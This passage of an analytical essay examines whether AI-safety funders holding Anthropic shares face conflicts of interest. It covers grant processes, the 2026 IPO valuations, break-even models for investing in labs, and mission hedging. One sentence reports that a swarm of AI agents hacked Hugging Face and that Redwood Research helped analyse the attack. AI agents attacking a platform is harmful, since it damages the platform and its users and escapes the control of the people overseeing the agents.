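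Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, later published a list of complaints about Anthropic, including its dropped promise to pause and a draft bill it had shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei answered at length. According to Zvi, he defended Anthropic by citing costly decisions it had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies.

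The Center for AI Safety, which Tallinn's fund has also supported, went further. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published a statement saying that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the center also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

These cases count strongly against the claim that Tallinn's money silences people. They don't prove that his shares have no effect, because he may have funded both groups before they became so critical. Whether they get similar grants next time will be more informative.

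Moskovitz and Tuna have a weaker record on this point. They gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but Coacci does not date the gift, and it may be older than their Anthropic shares. Coefficient is also the main funder of the publication Transformer, which printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and disclosed the funding in the same article. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action, a political group to which Anthropic had given $20 million, for hiding its donors.

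Coefficient gave Redwood Research, a safety organisation, a much larger grant of $36 million in November 2025. The following July, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the attack (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The work was useful, but the agents were OpenAI's. Funding scrutiny of a competitor does not threaten an Anthropic shareholder's investment, so it is weak evidence about bias. A grant of that size for work that embarrassed Anthropic would be better evidence.

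### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has a much stronger form of the same conflict. It owns about 25.8% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at a valuation of about $850 billion in 2026. Nearly all of its endowment is in one lab, so $w$ is close to 1. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it $22 billion, more than twice the assets of Good Ventures.

Its grants could soon be far larger than anyone else's. If it spent 10% of its assets a year, the rate in a projection Berger discussed with Smith, it would give away $22 billion annually. Three percent of that would exceed the roughly $580 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by late 2025, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*.

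The foundation's main safety-related programme so far is in "AI resilience", which roughly means preparing society to withstand harm from AI. Berger calls this one of the foundation's big areas and says Coefficient has funded a lot of similar work. Such grants may do a lot of good, but they also fit OpenAI's plans, because a society better prepared for powerful AI is likely to accept it sooner. Funding people who want OpenAI to delay a model would be a harder test of the foundation's independence.

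The people around the foundation may not push it in that direction. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, an interview from before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, Chan Loui said that the employees all had an interest in the for-profit company, which left few people "standing up for that nonprofit". The foundation now has a large endowment to protect, which gives it another reason to want a high share price.

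### Disclosure, recusal and selling

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A reader who knows that Coefficient funds Transformer can judge its articles about Coefficient accordingly. But readers can't tell how much to discount a claim when they don't know the size of the interest. Moskovitz and Tuna have confirmed that their shares are in a nonprofit, without naming it or saying how many shares it has. Publishing both facts would be easy and would end much of the speculation.

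Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to disclose close relationships and financial interests at least once a year. Depending on how serious a conflict is, the organization's lawyers may tell the staff member to inform the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or recuse themselves from the investigation. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list. The policy also discourages them from joining the boards of grantees, whereas Open Philanthropy took a seat on OpenAI's board as part of its 2017 grant.

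These rules are sensible, but they don't address the staff's shared interest in Coefficient's future budget. The policy defines a conflict as one between a person's private interests and their official duties. An employee who wants Coefficient to have more money for malaria nets has no private interest in Anthropic to declare. Recusal would not solve the problem either, because the staff cannot all step aside. Tuna, who chairs Coefficient, could step out of decisions that affect Anthropic, but her colleagues would still know where future budgets may come from.

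Selling the shares and diversifying would directly remove the link to Anthropic, though a donor may have to wait for a lock-up to end. The main drawback is that the shares may keep rising, as FTX's Anthropic shares did after its bankruptcy estate sold them. A donor who expects similar gains will see a quick sale as giving up money for future safety grants.

Selling shares in fixed instalments is a reasonable compromise because the donor keeps some of the possible gain and does not have to decide whether to sell just before publishing something that could lower the price. Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He has said he was open to improving it, and publishing a selling schedule would be one way to do so.

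But even if Moskovitz sold all his shares, Coefficient would still have a reason not to annoy Anthropic's staff. It now looks for outside donors who can give more than $250,000 a year, and newly rich Anthropic employees are obvious candidates. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger says "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that other donors supplied more than $200 million in 2025.

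Unlike a pledge, a binding transfer to charity, such as Moskovitz and Tuna's, guarantees that the gains will go to good causes, but it doesn't affect whether the charity is lenient toward the lab. It is a much better remedy for bias if the charity must also sell the shares.

### Letting other people choose the grants

A donor's remaining option is to keep the shares and let others decide where the money goes. Good Ventures partly does this, since it has no staff and relies on Coefficient's advice. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she trusts the grantmakers closest to the work. But Coefficient's staff advise the same donors year after year, so they have strong reason to think about the donors' future wealth.

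The Survival and Flourishing Fund has people from outside help evaluate grant applications through the "S-process", which Tallinn developed with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. The "S" stands for simulation, according to the fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. Charities apply, and the funders agree on six recommenders to read the applications. Recommenders and funders then meet several times and use an app to work out how much each charity should get. The fund publishes the recommended amounts, and the funders decide whether to pay them.

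The numbers in the app come from both groups. In its 2023 round the Survival and Flourishing Fund described them as estimates of the marginal utility of a grant, which is the good that one more dollar would do at a given level of funding. A small invented example shows how such estimates can produce a grant. Suppose a group that criticises Anthropic would do 10 units of good with its first dollar, falling steadily to 2 units by the time it has $500,000. A second group would do 5 units with every dollar. The next dollar should go wherever it does the most good, so the critics get money until their estimate drops to 5, which happens at

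$$\frac{10-5}{10-2} \times \$500{,}000 = \$312{,}500.$$

Everything after that goes to the second group. If the estimates for the critics were half as high, they would start at 5, and the critics would have no clear priority even for their first dollar. A biased participant could thus reduce a grant to zero by entering lower numbers, without refusing it.

Six outside recommenders make this harder because they can question a low estimate and enter their own. One past recommender, Zvi Mowshowitz, has called Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Recommenders may also have conflicts, since some may own lab shares, have friends at Anthropic or hope for a grant from Tallinn.

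Tallinn has also given individuals smaller sums with very few conditions. He gave the computer scientist Scott Aaronson $200,000 to distribute to charities as Aaronson saw fit. The money was for "speculation grants", which pay charities quickly, before a funding round is over. Such grants made up $4.8 million, or about 24%, of the $19.9 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute in connection with its 2024 round, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

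He still keeps a lot of control because he helps choose the recommenders, publishes his priorities, enters his own estimates and has the final say. All the money in the 2024 round was his, so no other funder in it could support a grant he disliked. That round equaled only about two fifths of the $51 million in grants he says he funded that year. A 2026 call for applications, according to a copy held by Granted AI, is worth $20 million to $40 million. It adds rounds on particular themes with specialist recommenders, and choosing the themes is another way to steer the money.

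There is no public sign that Tallinn has used this control to protect Anthropic, and the grants to Encode and the Center for AI Safety suggest he has not. But people have to take his fairness partly on trust. He could change that by giving up his final say over grants to groups that monitor or criticise Anthropic, and by setting aside money for them several years in advance. These groups would then know that their next grant did not depend on his approval or on Anthropic's share price.

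## Anthropic's stock market listing and the money for safety grants, 2026

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic set its offer price at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had earlier proposed. This made it clearer how much Tallinn and other early holders might have for grants. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic also enlarged the sale from 825 million shares to about 980 million, which raised $81.3 billion. A group of technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion.

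Trading began the next day. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. On 25 November they fell as low as $73.85. A six-session rally then took them to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They closed that day at $121.04 (UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*).

### Tallinn's return

Forbes estimates that Tallinn invested about $60 million over two rounds and now owns 1.15% of Anthropic, worth $15.6 billion at the offer price. That is about 260 times what he paid.

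But 1.15% of $1.5 trillion is $17.3 billion. The figures differ because there are two ways to count a company's shares: one includes only *outstanding* shares, which already exist, and the other, the *fully diluted* count, adds shares that people have a right to receive later. Anthropic's employees held around 1.8 billion stock options before the listing, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Amazon can also claim many more shares by converting notes it received for earlier investments. The Tech Portal gives both valuations.

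| Shares counted | Anthropic's value at $83 | 1.15% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | $1.1 trillion | $12.7 billion |
| Implied by Forbes's two figures | $1.36 trillion | $15.6 billion |
| Fully diluted | $1.5 trillion | $17.3 billion |

Forbes's figures imply about 16.3 billion shares. The Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* calculates from the prospectus that there were about 16.9 billion fully diluted shares in June, and the listing and private sale then added about 1.3 billion. So Forbes probably used a count from before the listing and may have left out some of the shares Amazon can claim.

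The number of shares is more useful than the percentage because it does not depend on what else one counts. At $83 each, $15.6 billion is 188 million shares. CzechCrunch's *Miliony dolarů pro zaměstnance, jackpot pro investory* puts the stake at $21 billion, which is what 188 million shares were worth at the opening price. They were worth $13.9 billion at the November low and $22.7 billion at the close on 3 December. The share count is still an estimate. Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) notes that estimates of the stake differ by billions of euros, and Tallinn may have sold some shares before the listing.

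By September 2026 he had given about $170 million to AI safety, according to his own published list. CzechCrunch reports about $150 million, even though its figure also includes biological threats and other existential risks, so it may be an older count. At the offer price, his Anthropic shares were worth about 92 times what he had given to AI safety.

Those gifts all came before the listing, so the returns argument now depends on what Tallinn does with the money. He has not announced any plans for it. ERR reported that Rauno Miljand, who runs Metaplanet with him, told The Wall Street Journal that he had been trying to work out how to use the expected proceeds for humanity's benefit. That is encouraging, but it doesn't commit Tallinn to an amount, a date or a cause.

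Tallinn can't sell yet because of the lock-up. If it runs from the pricing date, the 180-day limit for most earlier holders ends on 17 May 2027, and the year-long limit for holders of more than 0.5% ends on 18 November 2027. Tallinn holds more than 0.5% on any of the counts in the table, so he may have to wait until November to sell at least some of his shares. Employees could sell up to a tenth of theirs on the first day, and may be able to sell up to another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. The founders may sell up to 29% after about six months.

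### Money given, bound and promised

Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares are the most firmly committed, because the couple can't take them back from the nonprofit that now holds them. The nonprofit can still choose which causes to support and when.

Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds and matches employees' gifts of shares with its own non-voting shares, according to KSL. The match is three-to-one for some employees and one-to-one for others, so a gift of $1 million in shares can bring a charity either $4 million or $2 million. After giving the shares, an employee may still recommend that the money go to a malaria programme or an animal charity instead of AI safety. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

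Employees who pledge shares to charity also gain some power inside Anthropic. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, employees hold a special class of shares whose votes depend almost entirely on how much each employee has pledged. Together with the founders' votes, these votes can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees who care about AI safety therefore have a reason to pledge besides funding grants, but so do employees who disagree with the trust.

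The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is further from being a gift. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into the fund, or 846.8 million shares worth $70 billion at the offer price. Sultan and Shah report for Reuters that the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. It could give money to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly or help workers affected by AI. The board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% that Anthropic's value rises above a baseline the company has yet to disclose.

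Because Anthropic owns the fund, the fund's independence depends on rules that the company has not yet published. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions. This prevents the company from using the fund to buy political favours, but also means the fund can't pay anyone to lobby for stricter AI laws, which many safety donors think is the most useful way to spend money.

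The founders' pledges are the largest sum and the least secure, because they can be revoked. Forbes valued the seven founders' stakes at about $140 billion at the offer price (Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's $1.5tn IPO puts seven co-founders on path to $20bn fortunes each*), which makes the 80% they pledged worth about $112 billion. Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares in the listing, before tax, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*, so they already have enough cash to begin giving amounts that would matter to AI safety groups.

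| Source of money | Value at $83 | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna's shares | $3.3 billion to $12 billion | Given to a nonprofit |
| Employees' gifts and matching shares | Perhaps $98 billion | Bound to charity once transferred |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Set aside, but owned by Anthropic |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Promised and revocable |
| Tallinn's shares | $15.6 billion | No plan announced |

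The $98 billion is a rough inference. Sultan and Shah report that about 20% of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes, counting the new fund. The fund accounts for 5% and the founders' pledges for about 8%. The other 7% presumably consists of employees' pledges and what the company will add.

### How much could reach AI safety

Most of this money will probably go to causes other than AI safety. The Associated Press report on the listing, which KSL republished, quotes charities that hope to spend the money on fighting extreme poverty and improving animal welfare. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one Anthropic co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

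Coefficient Giving's record is perhaps the best guide, because its donors and staff resemble Anthropic's in outlook. It had given roughly $580 million to AI safety by late 2025. KSL puts its giving across all causes at more than $8 billion since 2014, while a comparison in Transformer implies only about $4 billion by March 2026. The higher figure may include money Coefficient directed for other donors. These totals put AI safety's share at roughly 7% to 15%.

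If the founders give in the same proportions, their $112 billion would provide between $8 billion and $17 billion for AI safety. If they honour only half of their pledges, the amount would be $4 billion to $8 billion. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The founders may favour AI safety more than Moskovitz and Tuna have, because it is their own field. Or they may feel that Anthropic already takes care of it and give to other causes.

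Tallinn has focused on AI safety for much longer than most donors. If he gave the field half of his shares, valued at the offer price, it would receive $7.8 billion, about as much as the founders would give it if they honoured half of their pledges. His plans therefore matter a great deal to safety groups, even though his stake is small compared with the founders' total.

PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are unlikely to receive much money from the sale of Anthropic shares, according to Transformer, which expects more to go through advisers such as Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation. The conflicts of interest that come with lab shares could therefore affect which safety work grows, as well as how much it grows.

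### A break-even calculation

To test the returns argument, let one unit be the good that a dollar of AI safety grants did in 2021. Suppose a donor invests $I$, of which others would have supplied a fraction $d$ anyway, and each dollar of new money for the lab does $h$ units of harm by speeding up AI. Later the donor grants $S$ dollars from the proceeds, each of which does $g$ units of good. Then

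$$\text{net good} = gS - hI(1-d) - I.$$

The last term is there because the donor could have granted the original money at once, at one unit per dollar.

The table applies this to Tallinn's estimated $60 million and $15.6 billion. The assumptions are invented, since nobody has measured $h$ or $g$.

| | Hopeful assumptions | Gloomy assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share others would have supplied ($d$) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
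| New money for Anthropic | $12 million | $30 million |
| Harm per new dollar ($h$) | 2 | 20 |
| Total harm | 24 million | 600 million |
| Part of the stake granted to AI safety | 50%, or $7.8 billion | 10%, or $1.56 billion |
| Good per dollar granted ($g$) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total good | 3,900 million | 312 million |
| Good of granting $60 million in 2021 | 60 million | 60 million |
| Net good | +3,816 million | −348 million |

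A critic could justify a value of 20 for $h$ by arguing that the first dollars did far more than buy computers, because they helped Anthropic hire its team and attract the billions that followed. A defender of the investment could reply that most of this would have happened a few months later without Tallinn, and that Anthropic's safety research offsets some of the harm.

Setting the net good to zero gives the harm per dollar at which the investment breaks even:

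$$h^{*} = \frac{gS - I}{I(1-d)}.$$

Under the optimistic assumptions, $h^{*}$ is 320, which means the investment was a mistake only if a dollar invested in Anthropic did more than 320 times as much harm as an early dollar for safety did good. Under the pessimistic assumptions, $h^{*}$ is 8.4. A 260-fold return makes the argument for investing hard to refute if the donor gives most of the money away and the grants are useful. If he gives little, or gives it when little useful work remains, even a very large return may not justify the investment.

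The calculation makes the original decision look better than it was, because it uses a return that nobody could have counted on in 2021. According to CNBC's sources, Tallinn did not expect a profit. Suppose he had thought Anthropic had a 1 in 50 chance of this success, and that he would otherwise lose everything. His expected proceeds would have been $312 million. Under the hopeful assumptions, half of that would have gone to grants at half a unit per dollar, doing 78 million units of good. The downsides come to 84 million units, so the investment would have done slightly more harm than good in expectation. The chance of success had to be a little over 2% for the investment to be worthwhile.

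That is a low bar for investing in a respected team, so the optimistic assumptions probably justify the purchase. Under the pessimistic assumptions, buying the shares would have been wrong even if he had known exactly how well they would do.

### The money may come too late

Tallinn bought his shares in 2021 and 2022 and may have to wait until November 2027 to sell all of them. Safety research often takes years, and some of the most helpful grants would probably have gone to training people who would now be experienced researchers.

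Waiting would still have paid off even if grants had become moderately less useful. If a dollar spent on safety lost the same fraction of its usefulness every year, that fraction would have to be about 60% to cancel out a 260-fold gain over six years. At 30% a year, the money would still do about 30 times as much good as it would have done as a grant in 2021, provided that he gave it all away.

If people lose control of an AI system before the lock-up ends, the shares will have funded no grants in time to help prevent it. A donor who thinks this fairly likely should now give away as much of his other money as he can.

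Donors who don't own Anthropic shares can pay for urgent work now and let Anthropic money cover later budgets. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, wrote that if the charities he cares about will receive a lot of money in 2026, his own dollars are worth more to them now. Alexander Berger of Coefficient said in July 2026 that it wanted to spend faster, partly for such reasons. Some current and former Anthropic employees could also offer their shares months before the listing, in a sale of up to $6 billion that the company opened in February 2026.

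These replies help only if the later money arrives. If other donors spend their reserves and the founders then revoke their pledges, safety groups will have hired people they can't afford to keep. Several groups experienced something like this when the FTX Future Fund collapsed.

### The field may be unable to absorb it

If Tallinn spent $15.6 billion over ten years, he would grant about $1.56 billion a year, 30 times what he says he funded in 2024. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Even GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing for more donations, because recipients need mobile phones and somebody has to supply them. AI safety groups need researchers who understand advanced models, and the labs can offer those researchers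 company shares.

A rough model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each doubling of Tallinn's annual budget does the same amount of extra good. Going from $51 million to $1.56 billion is nearly five doublings. An average dollar of the increase then does

$$\frac{51 \times \ln(1560/51)}{1560-51} \approx 0.12$$

times as much good as one more dollar does at the current budget. This is worse than even the gloomy assumption for $g$. The model is probably too harsh, because it ignores Coefficient and other donors, whose grants mean that the field as a whole would grow much less than thirtyfold. But those donors may be expanding at the same time, with money from the same company.

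A rich donor can also fund things that smaller donors can't afford. Safety researchers outside the labs could use far more computing time, for example. A donor could also pay salaries that compete with the labs', or guarantee a group's budget for a decade. Coefficient's $36 million grant to Redwood Research suggests that a single organisation can already use a sum equal to most of Tallinn's 2024 budget.

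It is unclear why Tallinn doesn't already give more. CzechCrunch reports that Forbes puts his fortune at a little over $20 billion, so he probably has a few billion dollars outside Anthropic. Some of this is in private companies and hard to spend, but his grants so far are a small part of it. If he has held back because he could not find enough good projects, another $15.6 billion will not change much by itself. He may instead have been saving his money for when it matters most. In that case, having the Anthropic shares may let him spend the rest more freely, even before he can sell them.

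### One concentrated holding may collapse

FTX's estate sold its Anthropic shares too early, but a donor can also hold shares too long. Tallinn's 188 million shares lost about $7.8 billion in value between the first day's high and the low six days later, about 46 times his lifetime AI safety giving, though they have since more than recovered. Analysts disagree about where the price is going. Morningstar put fair value at $92 a share, while Melius Research set a two-year target of $155.

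Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. If its customers spent less than it expects, it could struggle to meet these commitments, and when a company fails, its shareholders are paid only after its creditors.

Tallinn's side replies that if the shares fell by 90% from the offer price, he would still have $1.56 billion, or 26 times his investment. Kaufman adds that nobody would claw back donations that employees had made from honestly earned shares, whatever happened to Anthropic afterwards.

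This is a good defence of having bought the shares, but it doesn't justify keeping all of them. The first few billion dollars would do the field much more good than the last few, so a donor should not bet $15.6 billion on one company for the chance of $30 billion. He would do better to sell some of the shares as soon as he can, unless there is a special reason to own AI shares.

### Buying shares without funding a lab

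A donor can own part of a lab without giving it any money, by buying shares from an existing shareholder. Hussain Sajwani, a Dubai property developer, bought $50 million of Anthropic shares from the FTX estate in 2024, according to CzechCrunch, and Anthropic received none of the money. If he paid the same $30 a share as the other buyers ($3 after the later share split), his shares were worth about $1.4 billion at the offer price.

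If a safety donor had spent $60 million in the same way, the shares would have been worth $1.66 billion at the offer price. The table compares this with Tallinn's investment under the same assumptions as before, except that it counts no harm for the purchase from FTX. For simplicity, it also values the $60 million at one unit per dollar in both years.

| Net good | Hopeful assumptions | Gloomy assumptions |
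|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's early investment | +3,816 million | −348 million |
| Same sum spent on FTX's shares in 2024 | +355 million | −27 million |

The secondary purchase has less upside and less downside than the early investment. A donor unsure which column is closer to the truth may prefer the secondary purchase, because its worst result is only slightly worse than making the grants immediately. A donor confident in the hopeful column should prefer the early investment, which does more than ten times as much good in that case.

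Tallinn's defenders can fairly point out that in early 2021, when Anthropic was months old, investors could buy its shares only from the company. The FTX sale, an unusual opportunity, came three years later. Most of the gain in a successful start-up goes to people who invest when it needs money, so a donor who refuses to fund a lab gives up most of the return.

Public shares are easier to buy but have less room to grow. Anthropic's shares gained 46% from the offer price to the close on 3 December, an excellent return for two weeks but far below 260-fold. Anyone who bought in the offering gave Anthropic money, as Tallinn did, though by then it would certainly have found another buyer, while those who bought on the market afterwards gave it no money. In 2021 a donor could also have bought shares in large listed companies that stood to gain from AI. Buying them from other shareholders would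 have given those companies no new money and left the donor less dependent on one start-up.

These options make the returns argument a weaker defence of funding labs from now on. Anthropic's shares trade freely, and a donor who expects them to rise can buy them without adding to the company's budget. A donor who puts new money into a younger lab to fund future grants should explain why the extra return is worth the extra harm.

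### Shares that pay off when AI advances fast

Safety donors can have a reason to hold AI shares even if they don't expect to beat the market. If AI advances quickly, AI companies will probably be worth more and safety grants may be needed more, so donors would have more money when it does the most good. If AI stalls, they lose money but also have less need for it.

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran made the general case for this strategy, which she calls *mission hedging*, in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). An environmental foundation, for example, might buy shares in an oil company. If the company sells more oil than expected, the foundation has more money to fight the additional damage.

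Miljand applied much the same reasoning to Anthropic in September 2026. In his view, he and Tallinn win whether the company succeeds or fails. He told The Wall Street Journal that if it failed and its shares became worthless, that would be good news, because it would probably mean that nobody had reached superintelligence and humanity had gained some extra years.

The arithmetic is simple. Let $R$ be what a dollar of shares becomes and $G$ the good that each dollar of grants then does. The expected good is

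$$E[RG] = E[R]\,E[G] + \operatorname{Cov}(R,G).$$

The covariance is positive if the shares tend to do well when grants are most valuable. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. A dollar of AI shares becomes $10 if progress is fast and nothing if it is slow, while a dollar in an ordinary fund becomes $5 either way. Grants do 3 units of good per dollar in the fast case and 1 in the slow case. The shares then produce 15 units of good on average and the fund 10, although both investments grow to $5 on average.

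But fast progress might make grants less useful. There would be less time to train researchers or pass laws, and the labs might not listen much to outsiders by then. If grants produce only half a unit per dollar in the fast case, the shares produce 2.5 units and the fund 3.75. The case for hedging depends on how much safety money can still achieve when AI is moving quickly, which people may dispute even if they agree about the danger.

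Other donors weaken the hedge too. If Anthropic does very well, its founders, its employees, and Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit will have more to give at the same time as Tallinn. An extra dollar from him will then do less good than if he were the only donor whose fortune had grown. The shares would be useless if Anthropic's AI killed everyone, in which case, as Zvi Mowshowitz observed, they would perform identically to its bonds.

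Miljand's account also assumes that Anthropic's share price follows the progress of AI as a whole. But Anthropic could fail because a competitor reached superintelligence first, and then its worthless shares would be very bad news. Something milder happened in the third quarter of 2026, when AI was advancing quickly but the benefit went to another company's shareholders. Anthropic's growth slowed, which Mowshowitz attributed partly to OpenAI's impressive Astra model.

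A donor who wanted this kind of protection would do better to own shares in several AI companies and their suppliers, and to buy those shares from other holders where possible. A hedge is supposed to pay out if AI moves too fast, and giving a lab new money makes that more likely.
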